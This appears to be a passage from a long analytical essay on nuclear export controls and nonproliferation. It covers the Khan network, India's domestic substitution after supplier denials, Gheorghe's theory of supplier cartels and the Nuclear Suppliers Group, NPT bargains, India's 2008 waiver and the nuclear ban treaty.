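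Defenders and sceptics of export controls can both cite the Khan network. The controls failed to stop it for about sixteen years, but buying from it was risky. Kemp argues that Western agencies found some of Khan's customers because they were watching Khan. In Libya's case, a disproportionate share of American intelligence concerned its purchases, and agencies knew little about what was happening inside the country.

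Countries that worked alone were harder to catch. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse, about 34 years later. China's programme began in 1961, and American analysts remained unsure about it for decades. Both were closed nuclear powers that did not have to admit inspectors to their plants, so a small NPT member probably could not count on the same secrecy. Iraq, a closer comparison, was suspected of nuclear ambitions from the early 1980s but kept its centrifuges secret until after the Gulf War.

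If Kemp is right, stopping smugglers may lead an entrant to make everything at home instead of buying on the black market, and other governments then lose their best chance of noticing its program. Catch-all controls would rarely help, since nobody would suspect the buyer.

Kemp also claims that Khan often slowed his customers down. Khan's stolen design was advanced and hard to make, and his drawings lacked important specifications. Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have progressed faster with a simpler machine of its own. That is speculation, and the customers' behaviour counts against it. Iran and Libya had both started centrifuge work before they dealt with Khan. If a small team can develop a basic machine in about two years, it's odd that both paid a smuggler. They may have misjudged the difficulty, or Kemp may have underestimated it.

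### Whether denial creates domestic industries

Some critics go further and say that denial backfires. As with the pressure gauge, a refused buyer may learn to make the product at home, and its country may then become a supplier itself. But denial has backfired only if the country's industry became more capable, or became capable sooner, than it would have with open trade, so success after a refusal is not enough evidence on its own.

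The history of uranium enrichment offers some support. To limit plutonium, the United States promoted reactors that needed enriched uranium, which only a few nuclear powers then sold. Several countries started centrifuge programmes, at least officially to escape this dependence. They gained another reason to continue in 1973, when the United States briefly stopped taking new orders because it feared that demand would exceed its capacity. Nuclear Engineering International suggests that Pakistan may also have turned to enrichment because the United States pressed other countries not to help it separate plutonium.

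Denying states a technology can also make it more attractive. Wood and colleagues argue that efforts to stop countries from acquiring centrifuges helped turn the machines into a symbol of power, and that the governments of Iran and Pakistan used this to win support at home. This raises V in the decision rule, which works against the controls' purpose.

India is the best-known example of domestic substitution. Its 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and Canada responded by stopping nuclear cooperation. Canadian engineers had already helped complete one power reactor in Rajasthan, but India had to finish a second, which was six years into construction, largely alone.

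| Reactor | Construction began | Commercial operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan 1, with Canadian help | 1965 | 1973 | About 8 years |
| Rajasthan 2, Canadian help until 1974 | 1968 | 1981 | 13 years |
| Madras 1, Indian-led | 1971 | 1984 | 13 years |
| Tarapur 4, Indian-led | 2000 | 2005 | About 5½ years |

If the second Rajasthan reactor would otherwise have taken as long as the first, the Canadian withdrawal and its consequences delayed it by about five years. Some of the delay came from trouble at India's own plants for heavy water, which these reactors need. By 2005, Indian engineers could build a larger reactor in less time than the first Rajasthan reactor had taken with Canadian help. This fits the backfire argument, but India had wanted a self-sufficient nuclear industry since the 1950s and might have built one even if Canada had stayed.

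The industry also stayed small. Indian planners in the 1980s aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but the country had less than 3,000 that year. Domestic engineering could not make up for India's shortage of uranium ore. By 2008, the year suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, fuel was so scarce that Indian reactors were running at about half capacity.

The other Indian case concerns a cryogenic rocket engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen and lets a rocket carry heavier satellites. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation agreed to buy engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States objected that the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime and imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations in May 1992. In 1993 Russia agreed to sell finished engines but not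 the technology.

India started its own engine project in 1994. The first flight with an Indian engine failed in April 2010, and the first success came in January 2014, nearly 20 years after the project began and almost 22 after the sanctions. A rocket with one of the Russian engines first flew in 2001, so satellite launches were not delayed as long. The delay also had causes other than the sanctions. Police arrested the head of the cryogenic project in 1994 on spying charges that investigators later found to be false, and India would have needed some years to master the engine even with Russian instruction.

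The cancelled deal would have given India the means to make engines, so refusing the technology probably delayed India's domestic industry, even though people often cite this engine as proof that denial backfires. A supporter of export controls can fairly count up to two decades of delay as a success if the engine was worth delaying.

Restricting India's access to cryogenic engine technology probably was not an effective way to keep it from building long-range missiles. Cryogenic fuel is awkward for a weapon because crews cannot store it in the missile for long, and India was already developing solid-fuel missiles. It tested the Agni-V, with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, in April 2012, almost two years before its cryogenic engine first worked. The nuclear restrictions had a similarly uneven effect. India completed Dhruva, a home-built reactor that became its main source of weapons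 plutonium, in 1985, while its civilian power programme was falling years behind.

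## The case that suppliers acting as a cartel decide who gets in

In the 1950s, when Canada agreed to supply the reactor behind India's 1974 nuclear test, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States also hoped to sell nuclear technology to India. A seller that insisted on strict inspections risked losing the contract. Some analysts therefore explain the spread of nuclear weapons by how hard suppliers compete.

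The fullest statement of this view is *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) by Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University. She studies how countries that want nuclear weapons get the means to build them, rather than why they want them. She divides the market into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to block dangerous sales. By her account, open trade contributed to the programmes of eight of the ten countries that have built a bomb, all except the United States and Britain, though all ten also used other routes.

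The most important purchases in her theory are plants for enrichment and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. A country with reactors still needs one or the other to make bomb material.

### Why competing sellers relax their terms

Gheorghe argues that suppliers' competition for market share helps an entrant. Lower prices leave it more money for a military programme. A seller may offer a larger reactor, which produces more used fuel and so more plutonium. Most importantly, a seller may ask for weaker inspections than its rivals. The buyer does not need an open auction to benefit, because even in private talks a supplier knows that the buyer can go elsewhere.

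She illustrates the buyer's advantage with the formula for combinations. A buyer with ten suppliers who has four bid against each other at a time can form 210 different groups of bidders. With five suppliers, the buyer can form only 5.

These figures exaggerate the difference, since the first buyer still has only ten sellers to hear from. Suppose we score each seller's conditions from 0 (no inspections) to 100 (the strictest possible), and the scores fall at random across the range. On average, the laxest of ten sellers would score about 9, the laxest of five about 17, the laxer of two about 33, and a lone seller 50. This calculation leaves out that real sellers also loosen their terms in response to each other. But it suggests that halving a long list of suppliers tightens conditions only slightly, and that most of the tightening happens when only a few remain. A cartel should therefore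 find it easier to restrict advanced AI chips than missiles and drones, because few suppliers can make the chips while many can make the weapons.

The thwarters' remedy is a cartel of suppliers with common rules. Members stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, with rare exceptions, and require the same inspections on whatever they do sell. They can still compete to sell reactors.

In Gheorghe's theory, the great powers' ability to organise this depends on how many of them there are and how intensely they compete. A single dominant power can pressure every supplier at once without having to bargain with a rival. Two powers can each police their own allies if the two are on tolerable terms. Three or more find it harder to agree, and each is tempted to leave enforcement to the others. She expects nuclear weapons to spread fastest when several great powers are intense rivals.

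### The counts since 1945

To test the theory, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using dozens of interviews and documents from twenty archives. She then compared the market with the number of nuclear-armed states in three periods. The last column below shows the length of each period divided by the number of new nuclear states.

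| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Net change | Years per new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, intense rivals | 7 | +7 | 4.3 |
| 1975–90 | Two, milder rivals | 2 | +2 | 8 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 (North Korea) | 0, because South Africa disarmed | 24 |

The pattern fits her theory, but the first row makes the fit look stronger than it is. The nuclear market only took shape in the early 1950s, and by the end of 1952 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb. If we leave those three out and start in 1953, four countries got the bomb in 22 years, or one every five and a half years. The slowdown after 1974 is then much smaller. With so few cases, one country arming a little earlier or later would also change the comparison.

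Gheorghe also finds that the number of countries seeking nuclear weapons, or already hedging, fell from twelve in the late 1970s to one aspiring hedger, Saudi Arabia, in 2014. She thinks many of the twelve would have succeeded if suppliers had kept competing. Her theory can explain why a country fails to get what it wants, and perhaps why it gives up after failing. It does much less to explain why countries lost interest when a threat had receded or a government had fallen.

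### India and the founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Gheorghe's case studies show how buyers exploited competition between suppliers. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that they had a Soviet deal, and they later told the Americans about the perks Moscow was offering. India also used competition among Western suppliers. France had agreed in 1951 to a five-year reactor project with India, under French authority. India told the British about these talks, and in 1955 Britain supplied the design of a better reactor that India could control itself.

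The United States thought it could limit the danger by becoming a supplier too, because that would give it some say over how India used the technology. It provided heavy water for the Canadian reactor, and an American firm helped design India's first reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a licence from the US government. India refused to put its imports under IAEA inspection and accepted only looser arrangements with each seller. It produced its first plutonium in 1964.

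By the time India used its plutonium in a test, other countries were also seeking nuclear technology from abroad. France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea, and Brazil was seeking help from five countries. The United States and the Soviet Union responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. France and West Germany did not want to join but did so under pressure from both superpowers.

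In January 1976 the members agreed not to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and to require inspections of any such plants they did sell. West Germany did not comply immediately and went ahead with its June 1975 contract with Brazil, which covered both kinds of technology.

The conditions tightened again after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Until then, the group had let suppliers sell to a country that accepted inspections of the imported plant, even if it kept inspectors out of the plants it had built itself. Under the new rule, called full-scope safeguards, a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status had to open all its nuclear facilities to the IAEA before it could receive anything on the trigger list under a new contract. Accounts date this rule differently, partly because some suppliers adopted it long before the group did.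 American law required it from 1978, and Gheorghe describes Romanian leaders who already feared it in the 1970s. The whole group adopted it in April 1992, at a meeting in Warsaw, and exempted India from it in 2008.

### South Korea and Romania

South Korea began seeking nuclear weapons in 1969, when President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence. It approached Canada for heavy-water reactors, which suit plutonium production, and France for a reprocessing plant. Gheorghe shows how the suppliers worked together to stop it. France agreed to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade and to stop financing reactors it had already sold. South Korea gave up the reprocessing plant in 1976. American analysts had expected it to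 have a weapon within ten years, but by 1981 its president had ended the effort.

The timing casts doubt on how much of this the cartel did. The United States issued its threats in 1975, and South Korea was backing down in January 1976, the month the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its first guidelines. The pressure came from one powerful ally in a series of bilateral bargains. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that this kind of power played the main role. In their account, American military, economic and nuclear strength changed the incentives of countries considering the bomb, and political consensus in Washington made American commitments credible. Gheorghe answers that threats fail when a buyer has another seller. If France had insisted on its sale, South Korea could have called the American bluff, although it would have risked its main defence against North Korea.

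Romania was better at playing sellers off against each other. It obtained a small research reactor from Britain in 1966 by encouraging Britain and France to compete. The next year the Soviet Union offered it a power reactor on condition that it return the used fuel, and Romania turned to the West instead. Canada eventually won a contract for five reactors with an offer so generous that the head of its nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 a French firm offered a lower price and less intrusive inspections than an American rival, and won the sale of "hot cells", the shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium.

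Romanian scientists used the chambers to separate some plutonium in 1985. Romania could no longer get the foreign help it needed to expand the laboratory into a full plant, and it gave up in the early 1990s. Gheorghe counts this as a success for a cartel strengthened by American dominance. But Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator who drove the project, lost power in the revolution of December 1989, more than two years before the suppliers tightened their rules. The cartel kept the project small under Ceaușescu, but his fall probably did more to end it.

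### Other explanations for the decline

Early (2020), reviewing Gheorghe's article for H-Diplo/ISSF, accepts that the distribution of power affects what entrants can buy, but thinks two other explanations account more easily for the trend. The first is that the rules grew stronger. The NPT was followed by the supplier groups, regional treaties banning nuclear weapons, the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty and the 2004 UN resolution that obliges every state to have controls. The second is that suppliers learned from their mistakes. In the 1950s governments promoted nuclear technology with little idea of which parts were dangerous, and India's test shocked them. If learning explains the change, suppliers will never again sell enrichment plants as freely as before, however many great powers there are.

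The sale of the hot cells to Romania counts against a pure learning explanation, because one supplier undercut another on inspections four years after India's test, when every supplier understood the danger. The first explanation overlaps with Gheorghe's, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group is part of the rules that grew stronger. The two could be told apart only if the great powers became serious rivals while the rules stayed in place. Early points out that Gheorghe's data contain no period with several great powers, so her most alarming prediction is untested. He suggested waiting 10 to 20 years, which would allow a fair verdict between 2030 and 2040.

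*Nuclear Supply Dynamics* (Choi 2012), a doctoral thesis at Seoul National University, complicates the argument further by comparing three sets of exports from the 1960s and 1970s. Canada and the United States competed hard for India and compromised on inspections, as Gheorghe would expect. The Soviet Union had almost no competition in North Korea, but neither it nor anyone else paid much attention to the risk, because the market was small and Soviet influence there seemed secure. South Korea, where competition was moderate, faced the strictest conditions. The United States and Canada agreed on terms there, and each had a commercial reason to stop a rival from offering easier ones.

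Choi concludes that suppliers monitor each other best when competition is neither fierce nor absent. One case at each level is weak evidence, and North Korea differed from the other two buyers in many ways besides its number of suppliers. The comparison still gives reason to doubt that fewer sellers always means tighter control. A monopolist with no stake in nonproliferation may be as lax as ten competitors, and it has no rival to monitor it.

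Domestic production limits the cartel's power more fundamentally. If Kemp is right that a small team can build a basic centrifuge in about two years, suppliers acting together can block only one of the routes to enrichment. Gheorghe credits imported Pakistani enrichment technology with making North Korea a nuclear power, but the country's first test, in 2006, used plutonium from a reactor that its own engineers had built.

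### When a supplier keeps to the agreement

Each member of a cartel gains by making a forbidden sale while the others hold back. Economists use a standard condition from repeated game theory to work out when a member will refrain from doing so. Gheorghe does not use this condition, and the numbers here are invented, but it helps identify what could break up a supplier group.

Let D be the one-off gain from a forbidden sale, K the yearly value to the supplier of an agreement that holds, and P the yearly value of the market after the agreement collapses, with D the largest and P the smallest. The supplier keeps to the agreement if its discount factor, the d of the earlier decision rule, is at least

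(D − K) / (D − P)

With D at 10, K at 4 and P at 2, the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. At that level, restraint and the forbidden sale are both worth 16 in today's terms. Restraint brings in 4 a year forever, while the sale brings in 10 now and 2 a year afterwards. A supplier holds back if its patience is above the threshold and sells if it is below.

Now suppose that a country outside the group starts selling to the same buyers, so that restraint is worth only 3 a year. The threshold rises to 0.875, and a supplier with a discount factor of 0.8, which used to comply, will break the agreement. The organisers can restore its compliance by paying it 4 to turn down the sale, which returns the threshold to 0.75. The United States did roughly this when it compensated France over South Korea. A dominant power can also threaten to punish the seller, which reduces D.

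The formula assumes that the other members notice the sale and all then abandon restraint. But suppliers can sometimes sell in secret, and a group can survive a breach, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group survived West Germany's deal with Brazil. Both possibilities make cheating more attractive than the formula suggests.

Sellers outside the group have worried its organisers for decades. After 1991 the United States persuaded Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa to join, but not India, Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea or Pakistan, all of which Gheorghe considers capable of selling enrichment or reprocessing technology. She argues that members contained these outsiders by treating any purchase from them as black-market trade, so few buyers dared to approach them. Iran, North Korea and Libya still bought Pakistani technology, Libya through the Khan network. All three were outside the group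 and had little standing left to lose.

Members can also weaken the rules from inside. China has supplied reactors to Pakistan, which has never signed the NPT. Suppliers also set different terms. The United States has asked some customers to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and Russia offers plants that it builds, owns and runs. When Gheorghe wrote, China had not said whether it would demand anything similar. She expects Saudi Arabia to exploit such differences. If China made no similar demand, Saudi Arabia could use a Chinese offer to press the other two for easier terms. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that competition among the three powers is eroding the cooperation that nonproliferation has depended on.

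### How rival superpowers came to enforce the same rules

The United States and the Soviet Union, the cartel's two main organisers, had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other during the Cold War. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) explain why the two countries cooperated, using a game-theoretic model, archival documents and a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply with the NPT.

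Scholars had usually described the treaty either as a grand bargain, in which most states willingly give up nuclear weapons because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel that the strong impose on the weak. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither could have worked alone. Willing states will not stay disarmed if their neighbours can arm freely, so someone has to coerce the holdouts, and the superpowers can do this only if the holdouts are few. Suppose that coercing one country takes 10 units of resources and that each superpower would commit up to 30 to preserve the treaty. Together they can coerce six holdouts. If fifteen countries hold out, the bargain collapses.

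By keeping others out, the superpowers mainly gained influence over their own allies. France and China had become harder for their patrons to manage, which persuaded Washington and Moscow that an ally's bomb could also be a serious problem. Acting together let them share the burden of enforcement and protected each from exploitation by the other. The United States would have had little reason to restrain West Germany, for instance, if the Soviet Union had been arming its own allies. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier research.

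Leopoldo Nuti, a historian at Roma Tre University, is unconvinced by this account of the motives. In a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017, *Article Review Forum 68*), he argues that quarrels with France and China were secondary. He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that both superpowers needed to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. In his view, their cooperation against proliferation followed from this wider settlement between them. If he is right, such cooperation might not extend to a third power, whereas cooperation based on a shared dislike of unruly allies could outlast a period of bad relations.

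Gheorghe's account is also in tension with this one over how many great powers are best for keeping new states out. She favours one, because it doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, but a single power must also carry the whole burden of enforcement. Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, asks what will happen if the United States becomes unwilling or unable to enforce the rules alone, and whether China would cooperate as the Soviet Union did. The years from 1991 to 2014 fit Gheorghe's expectation better, since only one new state, North Korea, acquired nuclear weapons, though American dominance was not enough to stop it.

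### Whether the cartel protects its members' sales

Countries that the suppliers shut out have long suspected them of restricting exports to protect their profits as well as to keep the peace. The suspicion is strongest in uranium enrichment, where the rules that keep out potential bomb-makers also keep out potential competitors.

*Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* supports part of the charge. Four firms dominated the international market it describes, and the governments of the countries where they operated protected them from rivals by strongly discouraging others from building enrichment plants. Without the controls, the firms' owners could have retired old, inefficient gaseous diffusion plants, and the price of enrichment might have been lower. The paper adds that preventing proliferation is not these firms' main purpose, and that governments normally regulate or nationalise companies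 in such a position.

It also gives a cause of concentration other than exclusion. Gaseous diffusion became much cheaper per unit as plants grew larger, so countries without nuclear weapons never seriously considered building a diffusion plant. The case that controls protect incumbents is therefore stronger for the centrifuge era, when small plants could compete.

Between 1995 and 2015, market concentration rose in almost every branch of the nuclear export trade, including natural uranium, fuel fabrication and reactor construction. It fell in enrichment and reprocessing, the two branches that suppliers guard most closely, though both stayed highly concentrated. The measure used, a common one, is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. Four equal firms score 0.25, which American antitrust officials treated from 2010 to 2023 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

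If supplier controls were the main cause of concentration, it should have risen in the controlled branches and fallen in the others. It also rose in the others, for more ordinary reasons. Western orders for reactors nearly stopped, state-backed Russian and Chinese companies could offer finance that private firms could not match, and a new fuel manufacturer may need years to obtain a safety licence. These trends do not show how competitive enrichment would have been without controls, so the argument about excluded rivals still has force there.

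The Nuclear Suppliers Group concentrated its restrictions on the plants that make bomb material and left its members free to compete for reactor sales. This also counts against a purely commercial motive, because a cartel formed to raise profits would have divided up the reactor market, where the largest contracts are. But the group allowed sales of enrichment technology to countries that already had it, which preserved the advantage of those that had started early.

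The two motives can also support each other. A supplier would lose its protected market if the agreement collapsed, so the profits from that market raise K and make restraint easier to sustain. But those profits also give excluded countries grounds to see the rules as a commercial privilege, and the cartel relies on many of those countries to stop front companies and intercept smuggled parts.

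## The case that restrictions depend on what the holders promise

Suppliers can agree among themselves on what they will not sell, but they need other governments to search ships, watch exporters and join sanctions. Most of those governments have no nuclear weapons and have promised never to get any. Some analysts therefore think the barrier to entry depends on what the holders promised in return and whether they keep their word.

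### What each side gave in the NPT

In Article I of the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. All other members promise in Article II not to acquire them, and under Article III they accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to help others develop it if they can. Article V, now largely forgotten, offers members nuclear explosions for civilian projects at a low price that excludes the cost of developing the devices. The full text is on the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

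*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) uses declassified American documents to trace Article VI, on disarmament, to a fear among states without the bomb of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The superpowers' negotiators backed Mexican proposals on disarmament and peaceful technology to win these states' support. Four states still voted against the treaty at the UN in 1968, and 21 abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and India, according to the roll-call published by the IAEA.

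How much the holders owe depends partly on what one thinks the treaty was for. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lecture notes, identifies two concerns behind it: the spread of nuclear weapons and the superpowers' arms race. If the spread of weapons is the main danger, states without them already gain a great deal when their neighbours stay unarmed. But if the arms race is the main danger, and a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack, those states gave up something valuable and can expect something in return.

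### What Article VI requires

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member, including those without nuclear weapons, "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and achieve nuclear disarmament. Members must also negotiate on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article sets no deadline and no limit on warheads, and it assigns nobody to judge compliance. A member with nuclear weapons can therefore claim to comply as long as it is willing to negotiate.

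In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court found that such a threat or use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote decided it.

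The judges were unanimous on disarmament. The International Court of Justice (1996) read Article VI as a duty to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament, by negotiating in good faith. On this reading, states must conclude the negotiations as well as pursue them. The court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, argued in a separate declaration that the duty had also become customary law, which would extend it to countries outside the treaty.

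The opinion is advisory and therefore not binding, and it set no deadline and found no state in breach. In 2016 the court dismissed cases that the Marshall Islands had brought against Britain, India and Pakistan over the duty to negotiate, because it found no legal dispute between the parties. A later legal analysis, *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, describes the nature and exact scope of the obligations as uncertain.

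### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

The NPT required its members to decide by majority vote, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. This gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage in 1995, because they could threaten to extend the treaty only briefly. Shortly before the conference, the five holders gave assurances that, with some exceptions, they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. The members then made the treaty permanent, as part of a package that included new commitments on disarmament. The holders made further promises at two of the later review conferences, which take place every five years.

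| Year | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A test-ban treaty by 1996, talks on ending production of bomb material, and efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | States completed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force. The talks on bomb material stalled. |
| 2000 | An "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals, within a plan of 13 steps | One step was to preserve the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002. |
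| 2010 | A 64-point action plan, and a conference in 2012 on the Middle East zone | The conference did not take place that year. |

The holders partly disarmed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 22,000 in 2010, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled old ones. But states without the bomb had understood the promise to mean elimination, and the holders were still modernising the warheads they kept. Since 1995 those states have also had less to bargain with, because their own duties are permanent unless they withdraw. Withdrawal requires three months' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests.

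### How broken promises could weaken enforcement

The legitimacy argument starts from the burdens the rules place on an entrant. A state that accepts the rules gives up a weapon, opens its plants to inspectors and may lose access to useful equipment. Even a government with no interest in a bomb has to pay licensing officers and customs inspectors, and its exporters lose some sales.

Much of the enforcement falls on such governments. In *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls*, Hibbs (2013) estimated that perhaps 150 countries made what could count as dual-use nuclear goods, and he expected more of the trade to pass through middlemen in countries with no system for controlling it. A front company can pick the country that looks easiest, and the holders cannot inspect cargo in all of them.

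The UN Security Council can require a country to have an export law, but it has little control over how often customs officers inspect cargo. Supporters of the legitimacy argument think governments make more effort when they consider the rules fair. Hibbs found that many developing countries would not accept further restrictions unless advanced states showed they were meeting their obligations on both peaceful technology and disarmament. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out additional restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament.

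If all this is right, a broken promise does harm by weakening enforcement, years before any new weapon exists. In the earlier example of illicit purchases, a 2 per cent chance of exposure per purchase gave an 87 per cent chance of exposure over 100 purchases. If resentful governments check half as carefully and the chance per purchase falls to 1 per cent, the chance over 100 purchases falls to 63 per cent. Fewer governments may also join in sanctions afterwards. If the entrant's chance of exposure under strict controls falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the penalty from 30 to 15, the lowest value of the weapon at which it goes ahead falls from about 253 to about 196. That is still far above the 61 under weak controls, so resentment alone would leave most of the barrier in place.

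The Non-Aligned Movement, founded by countries outside both Cold War blocs, now includes most NPT members and has complained about the rules for decades. Its summit declarations object to "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries". None of its members was among the seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 1978 guidelines went beyond what the NPT required. India, a founding member of the movement, similarly called for the "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination of nuclear weapons" in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008).

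One remedy would be for all states to negotiate a nuclear trade treaty. Hibbs doubts that they could agree on terms and warns that existing controls might lose legitimacy during the talks. He prefers smaller steps, such as holding suppliers to their own guidelines and settling how the Nuclear Suppliers Group relates to the NPT.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that governments put less effort into enforcing rules they consider unfair. A government may enforce the rules badly because it has too few trained officials, in which case its view of their fairness would make little difference. A government that feels cheated may still enforce them well because it fears a neighbour's bomb. Brazil's case is also ambiguous, because having its own centrifuge plant gave it commercial reasons to resist more intrusive inspections whatever the holders did about disarmament.

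### India's exemption

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the full-scope safeguards rule, which had barred the country from nearly all nuclear trade since 1992. India tested too late, in 1974, to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, and it keeps its military plants closed to inspectors.

The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) allows the group's members to sell India listed nuclear and dual-use goods for civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, even though other Indian plants remain uninspected. Members must tell each other about approved transfers of trigger-list items. The exemption is based on India's commitments to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept an Additional Protocol for the civilian side, and follow the group's export rules. India also committed not to sell enrichment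 or reprocessing technology to states that lack it, to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, and to work towards a treaty ending production of bomb material.

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had agreed on nuclear cooperation in July 2005. The suppliers' text mentions India's energy needs, and American companies wanted to compete for Indian reactor contracts. The Bush administration also wanted closer relations with India as China grew stronger. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice called the exemption a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". Her case was stronger than critics allowed, because India was not going to give up its weapons to join the NPT, and the deal committed India, a potential seller outside the suppliers' group, to the group's rules.

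The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* gives the fullest account of the meeting. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls to end trade automatically if India tested again and to forbid sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption, and Rice lobbied foreign governments by telephone. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand apparently held out longest, and after they gave way, one diplomat asked a reporter whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty was dead.

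The objectors got a weaker text than they wanted. Under it, members are to consult if a problem arises, and the group keeps its existing advice to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become void if India tested a weapon, but any single member could veto a decision to cut off trade. American law does require the United States to end its own nuclear trade with India after a test, unless the president intervenes. Congress approved the bilateral agreement within weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

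Critics thought the suppliers had rewarded India for staying outside the treaty. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, called the decision a "serious blow" to the nonproliferation regime. Kimball, in *Unfinished Business for the NSG*, objected that importing fuel for civilian reactors would let India use more of its own uranium for bombs. India had been so short of uranium that making more plutonium for weapons meant generating less electricity. Safeguards on the civilian plants cannot prevent this use of domestic uranium, because the imported fuel never has to enter a military plant.

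Argentina and Brazil, which had abstained alongside India in 1968, later joined the NPT and opened all their nuclear plants to inspectors. In 2008, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, both accepted its decision to give India similar access to nuclear trade even though India kept its weapons. A government that had accepted all the treaty's obligations could reasonably ask what it had gained by joining.

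But the exemption set a narrower precedent than Kimball feared. India had spent 34 years under restrictions, and few entrants could expect to have its huge market or strong American support. In 2011 the suppliers also closed part of the gap that critics had complained about by tightening their rules on enrichment and reprocessing sales, with NPT membership as one of the conditions.

People who want a stronger supplier cartel can call the deal a success because one more potential seller agreed to follow the rules, while those who care most about fairness can call it a breach of faith. To choose between these views, we would have to know whether India's good behaviour as an exporter outweighed any cooperation the suppliers lost elsewhere.

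### A treaty written without the holders

States without nuclear weapons cannot make the holders negotiate under Article VI, but they can write their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The treaty has been in force since January 2021 and has more than 70 members.

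In 1996 the International Court of Justice found no universal ban on nuclear weapons, but it thought that existing treaties could be seen as "foreshadowing" a ban on their use. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to destroy its weapons by a deadline, but none has done so.

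The treaty adds little to the barrier to entry directly, since nearly all its members had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons shameful to own, which would lower V in the decision rule for everyone. They also see it as a way to carry out Article VI without waiting for the holders. Opponents reply that it puts most pressure on democracies, where campaigners can influence governments, and that it does not require members to adopt the Additional Protocol.

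Some supporters of disarmament doubted the holders' promises long before 2017. Anne Harrington's article *The Strategy of Non-proliferation* argues that American policy would strengthen controls on other countries without ridding the world of nuclear weapons. She compares this policy to extended deterrence, in which a holder promises to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. That promise is hard to believe because keeping it could be suicidal, yet the United States had to make it convincing. Harrington thinks nonproliferation similarly requires the United States to maintain belief in an implausible promise to disarm.

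### Threats, alliances and bargaining

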